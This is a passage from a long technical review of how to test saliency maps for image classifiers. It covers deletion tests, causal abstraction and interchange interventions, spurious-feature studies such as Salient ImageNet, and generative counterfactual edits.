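The two methods that do best on deletion do worst on the other measures. Chockler and colleagues argue that a low deletion area is not a sign of a good map, because many images contain several regions that are each enough for the label. In their examples, a starfish image has four such regions and a deletion area of 0.32, while a bison image has one and an area of 0.10. An accurate map of the starfish marks all four regions, and more of the image has to be deleted to remove them all.

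They have an interest in discounting a test on which ReX does poorly, but their argument is somewhat convincing, and it supports Mandal's explanation for the leaves. It is also a good reason not to compare deletion areas between images. The test is still useful when features are redundant, since the best deletion order in the four-pixel example still removes the redundant pair first. GradientSHAP and Integrated Gradients also tend to give scattered maps, so their low deletion areas may partly reflect the damage done to an image by deleting scattered pixels.

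A region that is sufficient for the label may not be necessary for it. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) treats the two properties separately. Covering a necessary region while leaving the rest of the image visible changes the label, and a complete region is both sufficient and necessary. Suppose the four-pixel network answers "zebra" whenever the score is at least 3. Pixels 1 and 2 are then each sufficient but not necessary, and together they are complete.

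Pixels that are sufficient for a label may produce it with low confidence, and revealing more of the image can change it. Kelly and Chockler found a small set of pixels that was enough for ResNet-50 to output "ladybug". When they revealed a few more pixels from the same photograph, the output changed to "eft", a young newt, although the network labels the whole photograph "ladybug". In a photograph of a washbasin, the sufficient pixels put the right label only barely ahead of the others, with a confidence of 0.04, compared with 0.6 for the full picture.

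For this reason they also define stricter versions, which require the label to survive several ways of covering the rest of the image or to keep a given share of the original confidence. ReX needed about 4% of the image on average to keep the label, but about 53% for a complete region with the original confidence. Such a region took up 59% of the image with Grad-CAM and 54% with LIME, a method that tests random combinations of image segments. The networks evidently use much more of the image than the small regions that are enough to keep the label. All these results also depend on what fills the covered area, because 4% of a photograph on a blank background looks very different from a training image.

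Chang and colleagues had found more artifacts in their maps when they searched for the smallest region whose removal lowers a class's score than when they searched for a region sufficient to raise it. They suspect that this is because there are many ways to lower the score of one class, since raising the score of any of the other 999 will do. Raising the score of one particular class is harder, so the search for a sufficient region is less likely to produce artifacts.

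### Changing one property by degrees

Covering a region, like pasting in a source tag, can't show which of its properties mattered. Penzel and Denzler, in *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, change one named property and leave the rest of the picture as it is. They give an image-editing model an instruction such as making a dog's fur darker, and produce a series of pictures by gradually increasing the strength of the edit. Then they run the classifier on each picture and average the size of the change in its output:

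property score = (1/n) · Σ |∂F/∂X|

F is the output, X is the strength of the edit, and n is the number of pictures. Taking the absolute value keeps changes in opposite directions from cancelling. For example, an age classifier might give a young person a higher age as their hair turns grey, then a lower one as it turns fully white, like bleached hair. Penzel and Denzler check that the score isn't just noise by comparing it with scores from the same outputs in shuffled order.

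A test of the method used three networks that tell cats from dogs. One was trained on ordinary photographs, one on dark cats and light dogs, and one on light cats and dark dogs. Darkening the fur of a light dog changed the answers of both biased networks but not that of the ordinary one. Darkening the background changed none of the answers. The property scores for fur were 0.0109 and 0.0110 for the biased networks and 0.0099 for the ordinary one, so for this dog the score alone would hardly have revealed the bias. Lightening the fur of all the dark cats in the test set produced a clearer difference, with average scores of 0.0047 and 0.0031 for the biased networks and 0.0015 for the ordinary one.

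Penzel and Denzler also compared their property score with saliency maps at predicting whether an edit would change the network's answer. For the maps, they based the prediction on how much the map changed between the original and the edited picture. On the two biased networks, their score was right 84% and 82% of the time, while occlusion, the best saliency method, was right 68% and 67% of the time. On skin-lesion classifiers, where the edit blended a colourful patch into the picture, their score reached 93% to 96% and Grad-CAM 78% to 80%. Their score has a large advantage, however, because it is computed from the network's outputs during the same edit whose effect it has to predict. The comparison still shows that a change in the map is a poor sign of a change in the answer.

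An edit can change more than it should, and Penzel and Denzler report some failures. But a person can look at the edited picture, whereas an interchange intervention changes values inside the network. A more basic limitation is that somebody has to name the property before testing it. Penzel and Denzler suggest combining their method with exploratory methods, and a saliency map could help with the exploration by directing attention to the fur.

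### Testing the reasons a model gives

Vision-language models answer questions about images in words, so they can be asked to name the property themselves. *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar, 2025) treats the model's stated reason as a hypothesis. The model first answers a question about a picture and gives a reason for its answer. A language model picks out the visual feature that the reason cites and writes an instruction to change it, and an image editor makes the change. The vision-language model then gets the same question about the new picture. A language model acting as judge gives one point if the new answer fits the change and one if the new explanation acknowledges it. The two marks are multiplied to score each test, and the final score is the average over all tests.

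On 120 pairs of images and questions, the average ranged from 0.435 for Llama 3.2 Vision to 0.674 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the scores don't apply to current models. The scores also depend heavily on the judge. When Qwen3-235B replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge and the writer of the editing instructions, Gemini 2.5 Flash's score fell from 0.674 to 0.555. Changing the image editor made much less difference.

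Redundant cues complicate this test too. In one example from the instructions of Ding and colleagues, the model calls a man a doctor and gives his white coat and stethoscope as the reasons. The edit replaces the stethoscope with headphones. If the model still answers "doctor", its stated reason may have been false, or it may have used both cues and the coat alone was enough. Changing the coat as well would help distinguish these explanations.

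Researchers also use deletion and insertion on these models. *Saliency-R1* (Gong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measures how likely the model's original response remains as pixels are removed, on a scale where the full image scores 100 and a blank one 0. For image captions from a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, deleting the top 5% of pixels lowered the score to 71 with the paper's maps and to 86 with Grad-CAM. Adding the top 5% to a blank image barely raised the score with either method. The main comparison covers seven methods but no random pixel order, so it ranks the maps without showing how much better than chance any of them is.

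## What makes an image feature a high-level variable

An analyst who tests a saliency map by changing the image has to decide what counts as one change. She might delete a pixel, cover a source tag or darken a dog's fur, and each choice treats a different feature of the image as a variable. A high-level variable summarises many pixels and has only a few values, such as "tag present" and "tag absent". Woodward (2015), in *The Problem of Variable Choice*, points out that many methods of causal analysis lead to different conclusions depending on which variables the researcher picks, so it matters which summaries of the pixels count as high-level variables.

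### Pixels constitute features

*Visual Causal Feature Learning* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2014) argues that pixels constitute a feature, as atoms constitute a table, rather than cause it. On this view, a tag can cause the score, but the pixels don't cause the tag. A causal relation requires that one thing can change at least somewhat independently of the other, and nobody can remove a tag from a photograph without changing pixels.

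The pixels settle whether a tag is present, but "tag present" doesn't settle the pixels, because countless pictures contain a tag. An instruction to "add the tag" is therefore incomplete. Chalupka and colleagues deal with this by grouping images according to their effects. Let T be the behaviour of some system that sees the image, such as a person's answer or a neuron's response. They write man(I = i) for putting image i before the system while leaving everything else in the world alone. Two images i and j belong to the same causal class if

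P(T | man(I = i)) = P(T | man(I = j)).

The visual cause of T is the variable whose values are these classes. It keeps every difference between images that affects T and drops all the others.

### Two bars that both predict the behaviour

In their main example, two hidden coins determine the content of a black-and-white image. If the first coin lands heads, the image contains a vertical bar, and if the second lands heads, it contains a horizontal bar. A horizontal bar in the image makes T more likely. So does heads on the first coin, but directly and not through the image. With some numbers chosen for illustration,

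P(T) = 0.1 + 0.4 (if the image has a horizontal bar) + 0.3 (if the first coin is heads).

| Bars in the image | P(T) when the image is merely observed | P(T) when an experimenter puts the image there |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Vertical only | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| Horizontal only | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| Both | 0.8 | 0.65 |

An observed vertical bar predicts T because it is a sign that the first coin landed heads. Drawing a vertical bar doesn't affect the coin, which is still heads half the time and adds 0.15 on average. The vertical bar is like a barometer, which predicts the weather but doesn't change it when someone moves the needle. Both bars predict T, but only the horizontal one changes T when someone manipulates it. There are therefore two causal classes, and the visual cause is "horizontal bar present".

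### One experiment for each class

There are about 10³⁰ possible black-and-white images of 10 by 10 pixels, so nobody can find the causal classes by testing every image. The Causal Coarsening Theorem reduces the number of images that need testing. In almost all systems of this kind, images with the same observed probability of T, which together form an observational class, also have the same probability of T under manipulation. Each causal class is therefore made up of whole observational classes.

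A researcher can therefore learn the observational classes from existing data, as ordinary machine learning does, and experiment on one image from each class. In the example, four test images are enough, although each needs repeated trials to estimate a probability. The results show that the four classes merge into two.

"Almost all" means that the exceptions have measure zero, so a system with randomly drawn probabilities would have zero chance of being one. An exception arises if the first coin adds 0.4 instead of 0.3. Images with only a vertical bar and images with only a horizontal bar then both have an observed probability of 0.5, so they form a single class. Under manipulation, their probabilities are 0.3 and 0.7, so testing one image would give the wrong answer for all images of the other kind. Chalupka and colleagues describe the two bars as equally strong predictors, and if that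 were exactly true, their own example would be an exception. Exact ties should be rare, but near-ties are a more realistic problem because a researcher with limited data can't tell 0.49 from 0.50.

Chalupka and colleagues construct the variable from the pixels, unlike methods that select the best of several candidate features, so nobody has to list "horizontal bar" in advance. Their method can in principle arrive at any function of the image. They trained a small network to predict the causal class, then used it to search for the smallest edit that would move an image into the other class. At first, almost 40% of the edits failed. The researchers tested the edited images, added the results to the training data and repeated the process. After 20 rounds only about 6% failed, and the edits added or removed horizontal bars but left vertical ones unchanged. The learned variable has no name, so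 a person still has to look at the edits to recognise a bar.

### When the behaviour is a classifier's output

If T is the output of an image classifier, no hidden variable affects T except through the image. An image therefore produces the same output whether we observe it or choose it ourselves, so the observational and causal classes are the same, and every run of the network is an experiment. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen et al., 2025) distinguishes a model's prediction, which the image always causes, from the true attribute, which the image rarely causes. For example, a photograph can cause a network to output "old", but it doesn't cause the person's age.

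Comparing different photographs can reintroduce confounding. Photographs with the Chinese watermark mostly show cartons, so a higher average carton score could be due to the cartons themselves. An analyst can avoid this by changing the watermark within a single photograph.

More seriously, the classes may be useless as explanations. If T is the exact class score, nearly every photograph may have its own class. Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2015), in *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems*, accept that the classes may be hardly coarser than the original measurements, and *Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences* (2025) assumes that there are finitely many high-level states. If T is the predicted label, an ImageNet classifier has at most 1,000 causal classes, but one of them is just "all images that the network labels carton", which satisfies the definition but explains nothing. A useful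 variable has to be coarser than the pixels and have a description that doesn't mention the output.

*Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* describes one way to find smaller variables. In a simulated group of neurons, a horizontal bar triggers a pulse of activity 80% of the time, and a vertical bar triggers a 30 Hz rhythm 80% of the time. The full cause has four values, one for each combination of bars, but "horizontal bar present" is enough to predict the pulse. For a variable to count as a cause of an effect, all images that share a value of that variable must have the same probability of the effect. "Vertical bar present" is therefore not a cause of the pulse, because an image with only a vertical bar never produces a pulse, while an image with both bars produces one 80% of the time.

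Chalupka and colleagues note that almost all possible systems have no such smaller causes. They take the presence of these causes as a strong sign of separate mechanisms. They consider it an empirical question whether a particular system has high-level causes at all.

This condition is too strict for most image features. A watermarked carton and a watermarked dog will probably get different carton scores, so the watermark alone doesn't determine the score. The four-pixel score has the same problem. Let A = min(1, x₁ + x₂), which records how far the repeated feature is present. The images (1, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 1, 0) both have A = 1, but they score 3 and 4. Still, A is clearly a good summary of the first two pixels, because the whole score follows the rule

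S = 3A + x₃ + 2x₄.

It makes no difference to the score whether pixel 1, pixel 2 or both bring A to 1. The average brightness of the four pixels does not work this way, because (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0) have the same average but score 3 and 1. A good variable may therefore need other variables and a rule that combines them.

### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction makes this idea precise by comparing two models. The low-level model is the network itself. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) notes that a network's computation graph can be treated as a full causal account of how its input becomes its output, but this account is too large for a person to interpret directly. The high-level model has a few variables and a rule for computing each one.

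Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, link the two models with an alignment. The analyst gives each high-level variable its own set of low-level variables, with no overlap between sets, and may leave some low-level variables out. She also specifies how the values in each set translate into a value of the high-level variable. The high-level model is an abstraction of the network if, for every intervention the alignment covers,

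translation of (network after the intervention) = high-level model after the translated intervention.

For the four-pixel score, the analyst aligns A with pixels 1 and 2 and leaves pixels 3 and 4 as they are. Setting pixels 1 and 2 to (0, 1) gives a score of 3 + x₃ + 2x₄, and so does setting A to 1 in the rule. The two models also agree for all other settings.

The values also need the right level of detail. Geiger and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a bird has learned to peck at anything red. Saying that the bird pecked because the target was crimson wrongly suggests that it would have ignored a scarlet one. "The name of a carton factory" is probably too narrow in the same way, since the wording of the watermark hardly seems to matter.

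### Swapping values between two runs

An alignment can also match a high-level variable with units inside the network. The Stanford AI Lab explains how to test such a match, using a network that adds three numbers correctly. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers, holds this intermediate sum in a hidden unit called L3, and then adds the third number.

For the inputs [1, 3, 5], the high-level model computes 1 + 3 = 4 and then 4 + 5 = 9. For [4, 5, 6], it computes 9 and then 15. If the analyst replaces the 4 in the first run with the 9 from the second, the model's answer becomes 9 + 5 = 14. To make the same swap in the network, called an interchange intervention, she records the value of L3 on [4, 5, 6], runs the network on [1, 3, 5] with L3 fixed at that value, and checks whether the output is 14. This uses only values that L3 takes on real inputs, so she doesn't have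 to invent one.

The numbers distinguish between several hypotheses about L3:

| What L3 holds | Output on [1, 3, 5] with L3 taken from [4, 5, 6] |
|---|---|
| First number + second number | 14 |
| First number + third number | 13 |
| Second number + third number | 12 |
| The total | 15 |
| Nothing the network uses | 9 |

All five networks would add correctly in normal use, so ordinary tests couldn't distinguish them. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps between two runs for which the network's output matches the high-level model's. When both runs use the same input, the swap changes nothing and the measure reduces to ordinary accuracy. The Stanford AI Lab reports that networks with perfect ordinary accuracy can have imperfect interchange intervention accuracy. There are too many possible alignments to test them all, so the lab's researchers use attribution methods, among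 others, to choose which ones to test.

For a small problem, a program can test every swap. Geiger and colleagues built a network that takes two pairs of shapes and outputs "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The high-level model has one intermediate variable for each pair. With three shapes there are 81 possible inputs, so replacing both intermediate values with values from separate runs gives 81³ = 531,441 cases. They designed the network to agree with the model, and it does in every case.

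With photographs, an analyst can only test a sample, and the choice of sample affects the accuracy she measures. Suppose she aligns some units with "watermark present", and 95% of her swaps are between two photographs without watermarks. The high-level model predicts that these swaps won't change the output, and they wouldn't change it in a network that ignores watermarks either. A completely wrong alignment could then score around 95%. She should report the results separately for swaps that change the variable's value, because those are the informative ones.

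### A mapping can be too flexible

High accuracy means little if the mapping between the models can be arbitrarily complicated. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that some mapping aligns any network perfectly with any algorithm for the same task, under fairly weak assumptions. One assumption is that different inputs produce different values in the hidden layers. A flexible enough mapping can then recover the input, carry out the algorithm's steps itself and pick hidden values that give the required output.

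They also showed this in practice with language models with random weights. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Interchange intervention accuracy reached 100%, although the models had learned nothing. This is the same problem, for a causal method, as a saliency map that looks the same after the network's weights are randomized.

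Most researchers avoid the problem by allowing only linear mappings, but that assumes networks store the relevant information linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that networks store some of it in other ways. They see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. For features in the image itself, the danger is smaller if the analyst fixes a simple mapping in advance, such as "these pixels form a tag". The danger returns if she defines the feature after seeing the network's outputs, as in the extreme case of "all images that the network labels carton".

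### Can the feature change while the rest stays the same?

Since an image contains many features, an intervention on one should not change the others. Chalupka and colleagues include this requirement in their definition. To set the visual cause to a new value, the experimenter must find an image that has that value but the same value of the other high-level variable. This is easy for a source tag in an empty corner and harder for many other features.

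The lower left corner of the PASCAL photographs holds a source tag in some pictures and grass or part of a fence in others. An analyst can change the corner without touching the rest of the picture, so it passes the test of independence. But if its two values are "visible" and "covered", then "visible" means a tag in one photograph and grass in another. Dong (2022), in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, describes the same flaw in total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease. The total includes LDL, which promotes the disease, and HDL, which protects against it, so two patients with the same total can face quite different risks. *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) argues that everyday causal claims often involve such variables, whose effect depends heavily on how someone changes them.

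The solution for the corner is to define the variable by its content, as "source tag present", and treat the region on the saliency map as only the place where the analyst found it. But variables defined by content may not have separate sets of pixels. A horizontal or vertical bar can appear anywhere in the example images, so both variables depend on all the pixels and can't be aligned with different ones. Geiger and colleagues let the analyst first translate the network's state into new coordinates, for instance by rotating a layer's values, so that each variable may get its own set of coordinates.

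A texture or a change in brightness can cover the whole image, leaving no region to cut out and swap, but an edit can still change it. In an example from Chalupka and colleagues, one variable is the average brightness and the other is the presence of certain shapes, and both involve the same pixels. Adding a constant to every pixel value usually changes the brightness and preserves the shapes. But if a white shape with a value of 255 stands on a background of 240, adding 15 makes the shape disappear, because 255 is the maximum. Chalupka and colleagues accept that some settings of the variables are impossible, and argue that physical constraints restrict experiments outside images even more. Brightness therefore qualifies as a variable over the range in which the shapes remain visible.

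Some features that always occur together can't be separated even in principle. No edit can add a square without adding a four-sided figure, so an analyst can't set the two independently. Other features, such as grey hair and old age, often occur together in the available photographs but can be edited separately. A generative model trained on the same photographs may still change them together. Bjøru and colleagues warn that a generator told only to make a face older may also turn the hair grey. If grey hair is a separate instruction, training discourages the generator from mixing the two.

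Bjøru and colleagues used such a generator on a network that classifies celebrity photographs as young or old. Among people without grey hair whom the network had classified as young, turning only their hair grey changed the answer to "old" for 32% (58% of the men and 18% of the women). Adding glasses did so for 0.2%. An experimenter can evidently set grey hair separately from age, and the network seems to respond to it. However, the pictures with grey hair were of lower quality, and the researchers acknowledge that this may have contributed to the effect.

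Their results for a second network, which rates attractiveness, show that separating features that tend to occur together can matter a great deal. According to TCAV, for men whom the network rated unattractive, a small step towards "arched eyebrows" raised the attractiveness score in 98% of cases. But when the generator gave arched eyebrows to young men in this group who lacked them, the rating changed to "attractive" for only 0.3%, whereas removing arched eyebrows from those who had them changed it for 21%. Bjøru and colleagues suggest that the TCAV direction, which comes from ordinary photographs, also reflected other features that tend to accompany arched eyebrows.

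## Intervening on salient features as high-level variables

A saliency map can suggest a variable such as "source tag present", and an intervention can test whether the network's output depends on it. An analyst who combines the two uses the map only to decide what to test, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the map being faithful. The full procedure is:

1. Compute saliency maps for many images of a class.
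2. Group the highlighted areas into candidate features.
3. Turn each candidate into a variable with a few values, and specify which pixels or internal units carry it.
4. Write down a rule that predicts the class score from the variables.
5. Set one variable to a new value, in the image or inside the network, and run the network.
6. Compare the output with the rule's prediction, and revise the variables or the rule if the two disagree.

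Different groups developed these steps. Lapuschkin and colleagues clustered the maps that revealed the source tag, then cut and pasted the tag by hand. ACE and CRAFT both group pieces of images. The later steps come mainly from research on causal abstraction, including work by Chalupka's team and a group at Stanford.

Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab choose which alignments to test using attribution methods and probes, which are small models trained to read a property from a hidden layer. In their network that adds three numbers, attribution might show that one hidden unit contributes nothing, which would rule it out. They start with a variable and use attribution to find where the network might store it. Steps 1 to 3 go further by using the maps to find the variable itself.

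### The procedure on four pixels

With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients produces the map (1.5, 1.5, 1, 0) for the image (1, 1, 1, 0), the map (3, 0, 1, 0) for (1, 0, 1, 0), and the map (0, 3, 1, 0) for (0, 1, 1, 0). The values for the first two pixels always sum to 3 if at least one of those pixels is lit. This suggests the rule S = 3A + x₃ + 2x₄, where A is 1 if either pixel is lit and 0 otherwise.

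To test it, the analyst copies the first two pixels of the image (0, 0, 1, 0), where A is 0, into (1, 1, 1, 0). This sets A to 0, and the score falls from 4 to 1, as the rule predicts.

Other rules predict the same result, though. One reader might take the map (1.5, 1.5, 1, 0) literally and conclude that pixels 1 and 2 are worth 1.5 points each. Another might guess that the network gives 3 points only when both are lit.

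| Change to (1, 1, 1, 0) | Network's score | Rule: either pixel is enough | Rule: 1.5 points each | Rule: both pixels needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black out pixels 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Black out pixel 1 | 4 | 4 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Black out everything except pixel 1 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 0 |

Removing the whole feature can't distinguish the three rules. Removing half of it, or keeping only half, rules out two of them.

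In *SUNY*, Xuan, Deng and colleagues (2023) use both kinds of test on photographs. They treat regions of the image, or filters inside the network, as hypothetical causes of a prediction. They measure how much of the class probability disappears when they remove each one and how much remains when they keep only that one. For a photograph that a network classified as "dog-sled", the sled was necessary and the dog was sufficient. They combine the measurements into two saliency maps but don't write a rule, so the method covers only part of the procedure.

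The plain gradient at (1, 1, 1, 0) is (0, 0, 1, 2), so an analyst who relied on it would not have picked A. The pair does stand out in the gradient at (0, 0, 1, 0), which is (3, 3, 1, 2), but that image lacks the feature. People who want to know how a network recognises stripes usually compute maps for photographs with stripes.

### Integrated Gradients as an intervention

The example used Integrated Gradients to find a candidate and a swap to test it. Geiger and colleagues show that, with the right baseline, Integrated Gradients can also calculate the result of the swap.

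Let Y be the group of pixels or hidden units that the analyst wants to change. It takes the values y on the original image and y′ on another image. Let F(v) be the class score when the network runs on the original image with Y fixed at v. Then F(y) is the ordinary score, and F(y′) is the score after an interchange intervention. With y′ as the baseline, completeness makes the attributions IGᵢ add up to F(y) − F(y′), so

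F(y′) = F(y) − Σ IGᵢ.

The attributions sum to exactly the amount by which the swap lowers the score. In the four-pixel example, the baseline is (0, 0, 1, 0) and the attributions are (1.5, 1.5, 0, 0). They sum to 3, and the swap lowers the score from 4 to 1.

The baseline has to match the original image everywhere outside Y. Summing part of a map computed with an all-black baseline does not generally give the effect of changing that part of the image. For example, if the score is x₁ · x₂ and both pixels are 1, the all-black baseline assigns 0.5 to each pixel, but blacking out pixel 1 lowers the score from 1 to 0. The baseline (0, 1), which changes only pixel 1, correctly assigns it 1.

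Geiger and colleagues note that computing integrals is an inefficient way to do this. A direct swap takes one run on the other image, to record y′, and one run on the original with Y fixed at y′. Integrated Gradients needs the same run on the other image to get its baseline, then 20 to 300 gradient computations, each with a forward and a backward pass. The result is also only approximate. With five steps, the method predicts a score of 1.6 after the swap instead of 1.

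Testing 8,000 units directly would take 8,000 runs. Attribution patching instead uses one backward pass to estimate the effect of replacing each unit separately, as (yᵢ − yᵢ′) · ∂F/∂yᵢ. This amounts to Integrated Gradients with a single step. For the saturated pair, the estimate is zero for each pixel, which is correct for either pixel alone. But replacing both lowers the score by 3, while the two estimates add up to zero. Attribution patching is therefore reasonable for choosing which units to test, but it is a poor substitute for the tests themselves.

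### Adding noise to regions of a photograph

Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, carried out most of the procedure on photographs. They called a feature core if it is always part of the object, and spurious if it only tends to appear with the object, so that a network could use it as a shortcut.

They took their candidates from the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained ResNet-50, because people can often recognise what the units of such networks respond to. For each class, they ranked the layer's 2,048 units by average activation times weight in the class score. The class score is a weighted sum of these activations, so each weight is the derivative of the score with respect to that unit's activation, and the ranking is gradient times input applied to hidden units. The heatmaps, however, show where a unit is active and don't use gradients.

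Singla and Feizi kept the top five units for each of 232 classes, 1,160 in all. Five paid workers looked at the five photographs that activated each unit most, heatmaps of those photographs, and copies altered to increase the activation, then judged whether the unit's feature was spurious. A majority judged 160 of the features spurious. For each feature, Singla and Feizi then collected the 65 training photographs of the class that activated it most and used the heatmaps as masks. Another round of judgments confirmed that, for 152 of the 160 spurious features, the masks marked the same thing in the photographs with the highest and lowest activations among the 65.

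The researchers intervened by adding random noise to the masked region, weak enough to leave the content visible. They avoided black fill because the networks had not been trained on blacked-out images. Without noise, an ordinary ResNet-50 correctly classified 95.4% of the photographs of the class "drake", a male duck. Adding noise to any spurious region, such as the water, lowered accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while adding it to a core region, such as the bird's head, lowered accuracy by at most 4.6 points. Some masks let in more noise than others, so the researchers repeated the comparison with similar average amounts of noise and found similar trends.

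The result for drakes is striking, but the comparison across classes was less sound. Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, point out that the original study tested core and spurious regions on different sets of photographs, and that the two kinds of mask could overlap. A network that tolerates noise well would also show little difference between them, whatever it relied on. In the new version, every photograph has a core mask, slightly enlarged to cover the whole feature, and the spurious region is everything outside it. The team also introduced a measure that allows for tolerance to noise:

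relative core sensitivity = (C − P) / (2 · min(a, 1 − a)).

Here C is the accuracy with noise outside the core region, P is the accuracy with noise on the core region, and a is the average of the two. The denominator is the largest gap possible for that average. If C is 80% and P is 60%, the measure is 0.2 / 0.6 = 0.33. If C is 60% and P is 40%, the gap is the same but the measure is 0.2 / 1 = 0.2.

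Across 42 ImageNet models from 2022 or earlier, the average was 0.41 for convolutional networks and 0.23 for vision transformers, which suggests that the transformers relied more on the surroundings. However, the masks came from a convolutional network, and the regions it marked as core may suit other convolutional networks better. Adversarial training makes gradients more readable, but it lowered the average for ResNets from 0.44 to 0.38, so the networks with more readable gradients did not rely more on the object.

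The study extended the annotations to all 1,000 ImageNet classes. One feature, probably "mountain", was spurious for "ski" and "marmot" but core for "valley" and "volcano". Whether a feature is a shortcut therefore depends on the class, and an analyst has to test it for each class.

### Editing through a generative model

A generative model produces an image from a set of internal numbers, its latent space. Changing one of these numbers can alter a single recognisable property, such as how pointed a dog's ears are. Noise can damage a region of the image, but it can't make this kind of change.

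Lang, Gandelsman and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining in Style*, introduced StylEx, which trains an image generator together with the classifier under study. The training penalises the generator if the classifier responds differently to a photograph and to the generator's copy of it, so the copy has to preserve details that matter to the classifier. StylEx then searches for important properties as follows:

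1. Raise and lower each latent number in turn for a set of images, and record the average change in the class score.
2. Select the number and direction with the largest effect.
3. Set aside the images for which this one change had a large effect.
4. Repeat with the remaining images.

This search doesn't need a saliency map, since it tries every property the generator can vary. Lang and colleagues then measured, on 1,000 images for each classifier, how often changing up to ten of the selected properties switched the classifier's prediction.

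| Classifier | Generator trained without the classifier | Generator trained with the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 82.7% | 83.2% |
| Perceived age | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Cats and dogs | 15.7% | 25.0% |
| Species of wild cat | 18.9% | 66.7% |
| Healthy and sick leaves | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Retinal disease | 0% | 100% |

When the retinal generator was trained without the classifier, it produced only healthy-looking retinas, so no edit added signs of disease or changed the classifier's answer. For cats and dogs, ten properties were too few, and it took 40 to switch 94% of the answers.

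People could recognise the properties. Given two examples of a change, participants correctly picked another example from two options 92% to 98% of the time, and everyone used the word "glasses" to describe the top property for perceived age. The classifier may still have responded to something other than the glasses, because the generator had learned from the classifier's outputs and its edit may include faint changes that affect the classifier but that people don't notice. Adding glasses with an unrelated image editor would help test this.

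Some newer methods use saliency maps to limit where an image can be edited. *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (Sobieski, Grzywaczewski et al., 2024) starts with a photograph of a jay that an earlier method had edited until a classifier labeled it a bulbul, another bird. The edit had changed the jay's head and feathers, the texture of the branch and the copyright caption, so nobody could tell which change mattered. The paper's method computes Integrated Gradients, adds up the absolute values in square cells of 16 by 16 pixels, and keeps the top cells until they cover, for example, 5% of the image. A generative model then repaints only that region until the classifier's label changes. In an image of a squirrel, the selected cells covered just the head, whereas selecting single pixels gave a scattered region.

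*Simple Localized Counterfactuals for Visual Explanation* (2026) describes a way to find the region with less computation. The method first edits the latent values freely for up to 25 steps and adds up the gradients it used. It turns the total into a mask, then edits again only inside the mask. One experiment used 100 photographs of zebras and sorrels (reddish-brown horses) and tried to change the network's answer from one animal to the other.

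| What the method edited | Mask | Answers changed | Similarity to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | None | 99% | 0.74 |
| Pixels | Integrated Gradients | 95% | 0.97 |
| Latent values | None | 100% | 0.74 |
| Latent values | Integrated Gradients | 100% | 0.79 |
| Latent values | Summed gradients | 99% | 0.95 |

Restricting the latent edit to a small area hardly reduced its success. *MaskDiME* (2026), which also confines edits to the regions relevant to the decision, reports a method that runs more than 30 times faster than its baseline.

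The edits in the second row of the table changed 95% of the answers and left the photographs almost intact, but the edits to pixels had no recognisable meaning. A program that searches until the answer changes will usually find a way to change it. Such a change shows that the region can affect the answer, but not that the network used the region to reach its original answer.

### Switching features off inside the network

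An analyst can also change the network's internal values instead of the image. Single units often respond to several unrelated things, so recent studies use features found by sparse autoencoders. Each feature is a direction in a layer's activation space.

In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), Kim, Kim and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of three vision transformers and labelled about 6,600 features by hand. To find the features that matter for one photograph, they used attribution patching, with each feature's median over the data set as its replacement value. They selected the most important features in the last layer, then worked backwards, choosing in each earlier layer the features that most affected those already selected.

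To test the selection, the researchers kept the selected features, set all the others to their medians, and measured how much of the class score this recovered on 1,500 ImageNet photographs. In a standard vision transformer, random features recovered 30% on average over selections of different sizes, while features selected with ordinary gradients recovered 74%. Gradients in vision transformers are noisy, and a correction that removes or rescales parts of the backward pass raised the figure to 94%. The quality of the gradient therefore strongly affects which candidate features an analyst sees.

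They then looked at seven ImageNet classes with known shortcuts. In a photograph labelled "freight car", the three most important features in one late layer responded to graffiti, containers and wheels. The team found the spurious feature in a single photograph for each class and switched it off for all images. Overall accuracy fell only slightly, from 84.9% to 84.8%. The class score became better at separating photographs of the real object from photographs with only the spurious feature, such as graffiti without a freight car. This separation rose from 0.854 to 0.904, where 1 is perfect. A method that analyses all the training images of a class reached 0.917.

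This is good evidence that the features contributed to the mistakes, because switching them off reduced those mistakes and did almost no harm to overall performance. It is weaker evidence that the method can discover such features, because the team chose classes in which others had already reported shortcuts.

### When the maps miss a feature

The procedure can only test features on the candidate list. Singla and Feizi examined five of the 2,048 units for each class and found more spurious features among the units ranked fourth and fifth than among those ranked higher, so there are probably others among the lower-ranked units. Their candidates also came from an adversarially trained network, so a feature used only by the ordinary network would not have appeared. They acknowledge that their set of spurious features may be incomplete.

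The control for this is to hold the listed variables fixed and change everything else. If the list is complete, the score should stay close to what the rule predicts. Suppose an analyst used the plain gradient and listed only pixels 3 and 4. Her rule would predict that blacking out the first two pixels has no effect, but the score drops by three points. She learns that her list is incomplete, but not what is missing. The test by Kim, Kim and colleagues is similar, because a low recovered score means the selected features leave out something important.

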